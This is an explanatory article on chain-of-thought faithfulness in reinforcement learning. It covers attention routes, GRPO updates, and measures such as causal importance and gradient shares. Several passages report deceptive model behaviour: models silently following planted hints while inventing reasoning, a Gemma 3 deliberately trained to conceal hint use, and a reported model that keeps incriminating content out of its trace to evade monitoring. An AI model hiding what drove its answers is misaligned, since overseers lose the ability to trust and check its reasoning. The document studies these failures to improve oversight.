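# Training language models to answer through their reasoning trace: attention masking, gradient masking and adversarial prompt perturbation in reinforcement learning

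## What does it mean for an answer to go through the reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text that a language model writes between a prompt and its final answer. Many current models write long traces, and developers encourage this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Writing out steps helps models with harder problems. People can also read the trace to learn how a model reached an answer, but this depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the trace reflects what produced the answer. A few related training methods are designed to improve faithfulness by changing how reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights.

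*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) illustrates the failure that these methods address. Someone adds a misleading hint to a question, and the model changes its final answer to match the hint. The trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint, so a person reading it would see no sign that the hint had decided the answer.

Researchers look for such cases by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) picks one wrong option at random for each multiple-choice question and hints at it in six ways, including a claim that a Stanford professor believes it and a grading key left in the question's metadata. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model, and found that the trace omitted the hint in only about 12 per cent of them. It used keywords to identify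 acknowledgements, though, so a trace in which the model mentioned the hint but claimed to ignore it would still count as one.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the mechanisms the model used. Those mechanisms are hard to inspect, so most studies infer unfaithfulness from inconsistent behaviour, as the hint tests do. The training methods instead start with the connections inside the network through which a prompt can affect an answer.

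### Routes from the prompt to the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Jia and colleagues divide the tokens of a complete exchange into the prompt (P), the reasoning trace (C) and the answer (A). At each token position, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which the next layer uses as input.

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. Position *i* has a query vector, and every position *j* has a key vector and a value vector. Comparing the query with a key gives a score *z*. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position *i* receives the values in those proportions:

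$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(z_{ik})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The sums run only over positions up to *i*, so a token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. As *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) describes, the model uses the keys and values of the whole preceding sequence for each new token, including both the prompt and the generated text. An answer token can therefore attend to both the trace and the prompt, and nothing in the architecture favours the trace.

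In the **direct path**, answer tokens attend to prompt tokens and take information straight from them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) measured this attention in DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, on questions it answered without written reasoning. The share of attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8 per cent, in layer 40. Most of the rest went to the system prompt and the worked examples.

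In the **text route**, the prompt influences the words of the trace, and those words influence the answer. For example, the model works through a multiplication in the trace, gets 35, and then answers 35. A trace in which the model writes that it will trust the professor's guess is also an example of the text route, since the words state where the answer came from.

A hint can affect the answer through the text route even when the trace never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a professor's endorsement of a wrong option. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of that option by at least ten percentage points, and for each they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. They then cut the trace after each sentence, pasted the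 part before the cut under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was mostly gradual. Because the new prompt didn't contain the hint, the hint could only have influenced the answer through the transplanted text. Across these traces, the word "Wait", with which reasoning models often begin to reconsider, appeared 30 per cent less often under a hint. A trace that doesn't mention a hint is therefore only weak evidence for the direct path, since the hint may have biased the reasoning sentence by sentence and the answer may follow from that reasoning.

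The **hidden-state route** also passes through the trace positions, but it doesn't depend on the meaning of the words there. When the model writes a trace token, that position attends to the prompt and can store information from it in its hidden state. An answer token that later attends to this position can pick up that information, even if the trace token is a word like "so" that carries little meaning.

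Brauer and colleagues isolated this route by replacing the trace with dots. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 rose from 54 to about 72 per cent when 100 or more dots separated the question from the answer. In layer 40, attention from the answer to the question fell to 3 or 4 per cent, while the dots attended to the question and the answer attended to the dots. To test whether the dots had a causal effect, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to be added but differed in the fact. They copied the stored keys and values at the dot positions from one question, the donor, into the processing of the other. The dots were the same in both runs, so their text could not account for any change in the output. With 100 dots, the answer to the donor question rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the candidate outputs, and the model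 gave that answer in 13 per cent of pairs.

Dots are an extreme case, so the experiment does not show how much an ordinary trace carries in this way. Brauer and colleagues also studied written reasoning on systems of equations and found that each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the position where the model wrote it down. At least on short, regular problems, the timing of the internal computation matched that of the text.

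The phrase "through the trace" is ambiguous because information can pass through the trace's text or through the hidden states at its positions. Jia and colleagues draw two paths, P→C→A and P→A, and both of these routes count as P→C→A. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction explicit. It calls a process faithful if the answer, given the trace, no longer depends on the instruction. The paper adds that the model can use both the visible words and the states at the trace positions, which formed while the instruction was in view, and it counts information in those states as having gone through the trace. A person who reads the trace cannot see that information. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt closes the direct path but leaves both routes through the trace open, so a method can meet its own structural criterion and still leave the reader uninformed.

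### One step of GRPO

Which of these routes a model relies on depends partly on what its training rewards. Jia and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate a response's expected score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

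At the start of each training step, the model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, writes a group of responses to each prompt. Jia and colleagues use 512 prompts at a time in their arithmetic task, with four responses to each. A verifier, which is an automatic check such as a test suite or an answer key, then scores every response without grading the reasoning trace. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the key and 0 otherwise.

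Next, the algorithm turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it. The standard deviation is therefore also 0.5 when we divide by the group size, as *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

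Suppose the prompt asks for 84 ÷ 12 × 5 and adds that a Stanford professor guessed 35, which happens to be right. The four responses might look like this:

| Response | Result reached in the trace | Answer given | Reward | Advantage of each trace token | Advantage of each answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
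| 4 | 30 | 35 | 1 | +1 | +1 |

The last two columns are identical because the verifier gives one reward for the whole response. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes the algorithm as assigning the same advantage to every token in a response.

The policy update comes last. The training program feeds each sampled response back into the network together with its prompt, a procedure called teacher forcing. The model writes nothing new in this forward pass. It recomputes the probability of every token that it sampled earlier, given the prompt and the sampled tokens before it. For each token *t* the program divides the recomputed probability by the probability at sampling time, which gives a ratio ρ, and the objective for that token is

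$$\min\big(\rho_t \cdot \text{advantage},\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon) \cdot \text{advantage}\big)$$

The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far beyond a narrow band around its old value in a single step. A backward pass then computes the gradient, the direction in which each weight should change to raise the objective, and the optimizer moves the weights slightly in that direction. Jia and colleagues split the 2,048 arithmetic responses into batches of 256, so they make eight such updates before sampling again. DeepSeekMath also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Jia and colleagues omit this penalty in the arithmetic and code tasks, so only the verifier's reward guides the updates there.

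Response 4 shows the problem, because its trace contains an error and arrives at 30, but its answer is 35. The update raises the probability of the faulty trace tokens, because they have an advantage of +1. It also raises the probability of answering 35 after a trace that ends in 30. Nothing in the text of the trace supports 35, so the weight changes that make this answer more likely probably strengthen the influence of the hint, either along the direct path or through hidden states in the trace.

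Rewarding a response with flawless reasoning, such as Response 1, can also strengthen the direct path from the professor's guess to the answer. When the network recomputes the probability of 35, the answer token attends to both the trace and the guess, and both make 35 more likely. The gradient runs back along every connection that affected this probability. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't distinguish between the two sources.

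How far this goes depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer. In the arithmetic task of Jia and colleagues, the hint is right 75 per cent of the time, so a small model whose own arithmetic is right less often than that gets more reward by copying the hint. The normalisation can strengthen the effect, because a copied answer that is correct gets its largest advantage when the attempts that don't copy all fail. If response 1 had also been wrong, response 4 would have been the only success in its group, and its advantage would have risen to about +1.73, against −0.58 for each of the others.

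Wrong hints should train the model out of copying hints, but they do so only when the responses in a group receive different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when most responses in a group receive the same score, their advantages shrink towards zero, regardless of how many are wrong. If all four responses copy a wrong hint, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that consistently copies hints will therefore produce few groups that could change its behaviour.

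DeepSeekMath describes a finer-grained variant in which a second model scores each reasoning step. That model could penalise the mistake in response 4, but its scores would not show whether the answer in response 1 went through the reasoning trace, because every step there is correct.

### The same data, a different update

One possible remedy is to make the reward depend on the trace. Jia and colleagues note that such methods typically need another model in the training loop, for instance to judge the trace or predict behaviour from it. Their own approach leaves the verifier unchanged and modifies the last stage of the training step, in which the network recomputes probabilities and backpropagates the gradient.

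Some of their methods rely on an operation called stop-gradient, which passes a value on unchanged in the forward pass but blocks its gradient in the backward pass. The update therefore treats the value as a constant and cannot adjust whatever produced it.

The methods change only the policy update. As in vanilla RL (the same GRPO training without any intervention), the model samples its responses with ordinary attention, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm computes the advantages. Depending on the method, the update then blocks attention from the answer to the prompt, holds back part of the gradient, or perturbs the internal representation of the prompt. In the example above, response 4 would still enter the update with an advantage of +1 on every token, but the method would change which connections can be credited for its answer.

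For a given batch and set of weights, vanilla RL and an intervention confined to the update use the same samples. After one update, the two models have different weights, so they write different responses. The intervention affects what the model writes only through its weights. When the trained model answers a new question, its answer tokens can attend to the prompt as freely as before.

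## Does ordinary reinforcement learning make answers depend on the trace?

Ordinary reinforcement learning might make answers depend on the trace without any change to the policy update. A model that can't work out an answer in one forward pass earns more reward by writing down intermediate results and using them, but a model that can earns no extra reward for using the trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 tasks and measured how their traces changed.

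### Causal importance and sufficiency

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is based on cutting the trace short. For a trace of *T* tokens, Yu and colleagues keep only the first *k* tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability *p*ₖ of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with *p*_T, the probability after the full trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero when two distributions are identical. Each probability defines a Bernoulli distribution, like a biased coin, and CIR is the average over all cuts:

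$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

If a model gives the answer 35 a probability of 0.9 at every cut, its CIR is 0 because the trace makes no difference. If 35 becomes likely only in the last few tokens, almost every cut changes the probability and CIR is high. CIR therefore also depends on when the answer becomes likely. A trace whose first fifth determines the answer gets a low score even though the answer depended on that fifth.

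Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the remaining text to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini returns the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace can pass with steps missing, so a score near 0 is more informative than a high one.

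Cutting a trace removes both its words and the hidden states at those positions, so a high CIR could come from the loss of the hidden states rather than the words. SR addresses this limitation because GPT-4o mini receives only the words.

### Results on 40 tasks

The main experiments used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model that could follow instructions but had not been trained to write a trace before its answer. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks on which the model already had some success but could still improve. They ran GRPO on 20,000 examples per task, with eight responses per prompt and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

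CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate matrices. In an extreme case, on the number-placement puzzle futoshiki, Llama 3.2 3B's trace read "reasoning process here" by the end of training, the placeholder text from the system prompt.

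To test whether the models needed to reason, the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately were about five percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the models that wrote a trace were 18 points more accurate. The low scores therefore mostly came from tasks that the network could learn to solve without writing anything down. On those tasks, a reader could learn little about the answer from the trace, but the model wasn't concealing a source, because the prompts contained no planted hints.

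Gains in accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with gains in CIR (0.17), while their correlation with gains in SR was 0.57. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, raised accuracy from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, SR generally improved on the ReasoningGym tasks, but CIR stayed close to zero on some of them.

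### Two remedies

Tasks with a high CIR or SR before training tended to have a high one afterward, which suggests that reinforcement learning builds on the model's existing use of the trace. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write worked solutions, and trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Then they ran vanilla RL as before.

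| Worked solutions used | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without worked solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63 per cent with the larger sets of worked solutions. So the same reward produced very different traces depending on how the model reasoned beforehand.

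Their other remedy adds SR or CIR to the reward and needs no worked solutions. To save computation, they estimate CIR from ten cuts per trace. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RL. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved. The added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model's initial accuracy was near zero.

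### When monitorability rises during training

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found more favourable cases. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect what influenced the answer. Most of the paper's tests plant a hint in the prompt and use a second model to look for its influence in the trace. The score is the share of influenced responses that the second model catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced responses that it correctly passes.

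They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps, and its size depended on the training data. Averaged over the two models, the score rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following data, in which a response must satisfy explicit constraints, and by 0.15 with a mixture of all the data. It rose by 0.11 with mathematics alone and by 0.06 with science. Over the next 500 steps, the score rose by another 0.09 with the mixture but fell by 0.04 with mathematics.

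Instruction-following data also helped when it came later. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.54 after training on the other subjects and reached 0.64 with a further 600 steps on instruction-following. In separate mathematics runs with the smaller model, the average score was 0.21 with very hard problems and 0.39 with easy ones. Raising the maximum response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29.

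Both models had learned to write long traces before the experiment, unlike Yu and colleagues' models. That fits the effect of the worked solutions, though the comparison is loose because the two studies measure different things.

However, higher monitorability does not mean that the answer goes through the trace. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability tended to rise with attention from the answer to the prompt and fall with attention from the answer to the trace, so the more monitorable models may have made more use of the direct path from prompt to answer. Attention weights alone don't prove this, so they also changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. This test mostly agreed with the monitorability score for Qwen3-4B, but agreement varied by task for the smaller model.

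### Silent use of hints

Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to exploit answer hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning. The model reached 98 per cent accuracy with hints and 38 per cent without, and never mentioned a hint in its trace. Because they trained for this behaviour in order to study it, the result shows that GRPO can produce complete concealment, but not how often vanilla RL does.

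They also looked for the change inside the network, using tools trained to reconstruct the original model's activations. The reconstruction errors suggested that new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. But the part specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change from training, and the tools could not distinguish reading a hint from a harmless change of format.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared public checkpoints from successive stages of training OLMo-3, a model that nobody trained to hide hints. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, OLMo-3 followed hints most often but also disclosed them most often. Training on preferences between responses then made it follow hints less often but conceal them more often. It tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer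 and present it as its own. The final stage, reinforcement learning with a verifier, made the model follow hints even less often but did not restore the earlier rate of disclosure.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it has more control over its trace and includes less incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

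### Difficulty and early commitment

The trace also matters more when the task is harder for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that led to correct answers, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on the exam questions of MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Its normal accuracy was 86.5 per cent on GSM8K and 57.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard.

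The kind of error differed between these datasets, so Jia and Mu also put numerical errors into the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard. On these problems, 64.5 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with 3.9 per cent for numerical errors on GSM8K. The exact rate for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole is less certain. In a random sample, human annotators attributed 24 per cent of its outcomes to the planted error, compared with 44 per cent under the automatic labels. The human figure was still higher than on MMLU or GSM8K.

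Llama 3.1 8B showed broadly the same pattern. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was much less affected, with at most 16.8 per cent wrong on any dataset. The researchers attribute this to its habit of checking its own work. A model can recover from a planted error without using the direct path, by looking back at the question and writing the correct figures later in the trace.

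A model that needs its trace may not need all of it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each sentence, forced an answer and looked for the largest jump in the model's confidence. They kept only traces where reasoning had clearly helped. Gemma 4 often settled on its final answer after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Later sentences often contained doubts and rechecks but barely affected the answer.

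Scalena and colleagues confirmed the difference by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers up to the point of commitment and discarded the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed the same share of numbers after that point, it stayed the same in 95 per cent. An answer the model commits to early can therefore still depend on the trace, but a reader can't assume that a late recheck had any influence.

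### Where vanilla RL is most likely to teach a shortcut

Jia and Mu found that the trace matters more on harder tasks, yet Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder test questions. The hints in the second study's prompts probably explain the difference. A model that can't solve a hard problem in one pass has to work in the trace, unless the prompt offers an easier way to an answer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models fall back on hints when they can't reliably derive the answer.

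The shortcut also has to be easy. Dhoot and colleagues gave eleven models hints pointing to a wrong answer. The simple hint stated the answer in the question's metadata, while the other was an expression the model had to compute to find it. All eleven models followed the simple hint more often than chance, often without disclosing it. With the computed hint, the rate of undisclosed following fell close to the no-hint baseline for most models. The experiment doesn't show whether they were unable to decode the hint or less willing to use it once they had to reason openly. Which tasks are easy also varies by model. Most needed a trace for multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did.

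Vanilla RL is therefore most likely to teach a shortcut when the model rarely reaches the right answer by reasoning and the prompt contains a simple hint that is usually correct, as in the arithmetic task of *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. Without a hint, the main risk is on tasks such as rotating a matrix or counting bits, where the model can learn to produce the answer directly, without using the trace's content. Vanilla RL alone can strengthen the answer's dependence on the trace on multi-step problems without a hint, such as those in the hardest level of MATH.

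## How is dependence on the trace measured?

Yu and colleagues cut traces short to see whether the answer changed, while Xiong and colleagues looked for signs of a planted hint in the text. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because a trace can fail in different ways. Jia and colleagues define three properties that a faithful trace should have, without referring to a particular task or hint.

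### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Two of the properties rely on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If each possible answer *a* has a probability *p(a)*, the entropy of the answer is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one answer is certain, about 0.33 when two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.69 when two answers are equally likely.

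A trace is **sufficient** if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, which means that *H(A | C)* is low. It is **complete** if the prompt adds almost nothing for someone who already has the trace. The conditional mutual information between prompt and answer is then close to zero:

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \approx 0$$

A trace is **necessary** if changing it changes the answer. Researchers have to alter the trace to test this, because transcripts alone can't establish it.

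Suppose a model writes out the sum 3 + 4 in its trace and answers 7, but would have answered 7 whatever the trace contained. The trace is sufficient, because the answer can be predicted from it, and complete, because the prompt adds nothing to that prediction, but it isn't necessary. Suppose another model works through a division in its trace, then answers with a professor's guess from the prompt whenever the guess is close to its own result. This trace is necessary, because changing it can change the answer, but incomplete, because a reader who also knows the guess can predict the answer better. Completeness means little by itself, because a model that answers at random also has a complete trace, since the prompt can't help predict a random answer.

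Under a single probability distribution, sufficiency implies completeness, although Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent. Entropy can't be negative, so *I(P; A | C)* can't exceed *H(A | C)*. If the trace leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt can't add any information about it. The measured values can still be inconsistent with this, because Jia and colleagues use one model to measure sufficiency and another for completeness.

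### Answer entropy and masked attention

To measure sufficiency, they give the trace to a separate reference model *q* and compute the entropy of its prediction:

$$\text{Suff} = H_q(A \mid C)$$

A lower value is better. Because the measure uses a separate reference model, it tests whether the trace informs an outside reader. But as written, the formula depends only on the reference model's confidence, not on whether it predicts the evaluated model's answer. In the earlier GRPO example, one response reached 30 in its trace and then answered 35. A reference model that confidently predicted 30 would give this trace a good score.

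For completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues run the evaluated model with some of its attention blocked. They write *p(A | P, C)* for its ordinary distribution over answers, *p(A | C)* for the distribution when answer tokens can't attend to the prompt, and *p(A | P)* for the distribution when answer tokens can't attend to the trace. They compare these using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

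$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big)$$

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

DE stands for direct effect. A low KL-DE suggests that the answer barely depends on the direct path, and a high KL-Nec suggests that the answer depends on the trace.

For example, a model ordinarily gives 35 a probability of 0.9 and 30 a probability of 0.1. With the prompt blocked, it gives each a probability of 0.5. Then

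$$\text{KL-DE} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.51.

The average KL-DE over many exchanges would equal the mutual information in the definition of completeness if the masked model gave the true distribution of answers for each trace text. It may not, for two reasons. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt leaves the hidden-state route open, as Wang and colleagues point out in their analysis of masking, and this can make KL-DE too low. A model that has never answered with part of its attention blocked may also answer badly, which can make KL-DE too high.

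KL-Nec can understate dependence on the trace when the prompt contains the same information. If the model writes in its trace that it will trust the professor and answer 35, blocking the trace may have little effect, because the answer tokens can still attend to the guess in the prompt. KL-Nec would then be low even though the model had used its trace and disclosed the hint.

Jia and colleagues also compute both measures with the reference model *q* in place of the evaluated model. An auditor can do this from the evaluated model's text, without its weights. The reference version of KL-DE is a useful outside check on whether the trace supports the answer. The reference version of KL-Nec is harder to interpret because it measures whether *q* needs the trace. If *q* can solve the problem from the prompt alone, KL-Nec may be small even when the evaluated model relied on its reasoning.

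### Why KL-DE misleads when answers are nearly certain

Reinforcement learning often leaves a model almost certain of its answers, which makes KL-DE hard to interpret. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of the model's ordinary answer distribution but did not simply rise or fall with that entropy.

An example with two possible answers shows how this can happen. Suppose that blocking the prompt cuts the odds of the preferred answer to a tenth. A model that gave that answer a probability of 0.9 falls to about 0.47, and KL-DE is 0.41 nats. A model that started at 0.9999 falls only to about 0.999, and KL-DE is below 0.001 nats. The prompt contributed equally to the odds in both cases, but judged by KL-DE, the second model seems hardly to use it.

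The opposite problem arises when blocking the prompt reverses the preferred answer. If the probabilities of two answers change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the KL-DE is 1.76 nats. If they change from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.001 and 0.999, it is 6.89 nats, almost four times as high, although the preferred answer switches in both cases. As a model grows more certain during training, its KL-DE can therefore change a great deal even if its use of the prompt stays the same.

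### Gradient shares

Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients. They feed in the prompt, trace and answer with ordinary attention and compute the answer loss *L_A*, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. For each token *t*, they then measure how sensitive this loss is to a small change in the token's embedding *e_t*, the vector that represents the token at the network's input:

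$$g_t = \left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_A}{\partial e_t} \right\|_2$$

Adding these values up separately over the prompt, the trace and the answer gives three totals, *G_P*, *G_C* and *G_A*. The two measures are shares of their sum:

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

If the totals are 6 for the prompt, 3 for the trace and 1 for the answer, Grad-DE is 0.6 and Grad-Nec is 0.3. Lower Grad-DE and higher Grad-Nec are better.

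On the code-repair model, Grad-DE varied much more smoothly with entropy than KL-DE did. Using shares probably helps. When there are two possible answers and the model gives the chosen one probability *p*, every *g_t* contains the factor 1 − *p*, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share.

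A drawback of this construction is that the shares have a common denominator, so a rise in Grad-Nec largely mirrors a fall in Grad-DE unless the answer's own share changes. The two are therefore not independent evidence. The shares also depend on the trace's length, because the sums run over tokens. If the example's trace doubled in length and its tokens kept the same average gradient, the totals would be 6, 6 and 1. Grad-DE would fall from 0.6 to 0.46 and Grad-Nec would rise from 0.3 to 0.46, although no token had become more or less influential.

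Gradients also estimate only the effect of a tiny change in an embedding, whereas someone testing whether the trace matters would replace a word or a whole step. Jia and colleagues use the gradient as an approximation because running such replacements throughout training would take too much compute. They describe all their measures as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

A further difficulty concerns the name "direct effect". The argument here is an inference from the definition of the gradient, not a result that Jia and colleagues report. Computing the gradient holds the words of the trace fixed, but the hidden states at the trace positions still depend on the prompt. With *h_C* for those hidden states, the gradient at a prompt token has two parts:

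$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_A}{d e_t} = \underbrace{\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_A}{\partial e_t}\right|_{h_C}}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_A}{\partial h_C}\,\frac{\partial h_C}{\partial e_t}}_{\text{hidden-state route}}$$

Grad-DE therefore combines the direct path with the hidden-state route. For example, it would include the influence that Brauer and colleagues found passing through hidden states at the dots. The text route adds nothing to the gradient at a prompt token, because the calculation holds the words of the trace fixed.

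KL-DE and Grad-DE thus measure different things, although Jia and colleagues use both for completeness. If a model moved all its use of the prompt from the direct path into hidden states at trace positions, KL-DE could fall to zero while Grad-DE stayed high. Grad-DE is arguably the better guide for someone who reads the trace, because it covers both routes and neither is visible in the words. But a fall in Grad-DE does not show which route weakened. Researchers could find out by recomputing the gradient with a stop-gradient on the attention from answer tokens to prompt tokens. Any remaining gradient at the prompt would have come through the hidden states.

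### The check on hinted questions

Jia and colleagues tested their measures on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They added hints to the questions and kept only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3 per cent, so Qwen3-8B was more faithful by this criterion.

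The entropy and gradient measures gave the same order without using the judges' labels. Qwen3-8B had lower answer entropy, lower Grad-DE and higher Grad-Nec. KL-Nec reversed the order, with a statistically significant difference, so Jia and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. The redundancy problem could explain the reversal. A model that openly follows a hint in its trace may give the same answer when it can see only the prompt, because the prompt still contains the hint.

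This is weak validation, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are also too closely linked to count as separate successes. The significance tests show that the models differ on each measure, but the models also differ in size and training. For example, a difference in trace length could affect the gradient shares even if the models were equally faithful.

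Disclosure is also an imperfect standard because a hint that the trace never mentions can still act through its text, as Macar and colleagues found with their transplanted traces. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such traces can be faithful. It replaces the whole trace with three dots in examples that a hint test had classed as unfaithful. If the answer changes, the trace counts as faithful on this second test.

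### Tests that edit the trace or the question

Replacing the trace with dots is one of the tests that need no gradients or attention masks. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice datasets. They intended each test to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, not to prove it faithful.

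In **early answering**, researchers cut the trace off before the first sentence and after each sentence, and ask the model for an answer each time. They plot how often this answer matches the one the model gave with the full trace. The score is the area above this curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that gives its final answer at every cut scores 0, and one that reaches it halfway through the trace scores about 0.5. The causal importance measure of Yu and colleagues uses similar cuts but records changes in probability instead of changes in the answer.

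Lanham and colleagues found early-answering scores of 0.44 on algebra word problems and 0.02 on easy school science questions. The scores had little relation to how much reasoning improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its trace even when the trace barely improves its accuracy. On the logic questions of LogiQA, for example, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the score was 0.26, the second highest of the eight tasks.

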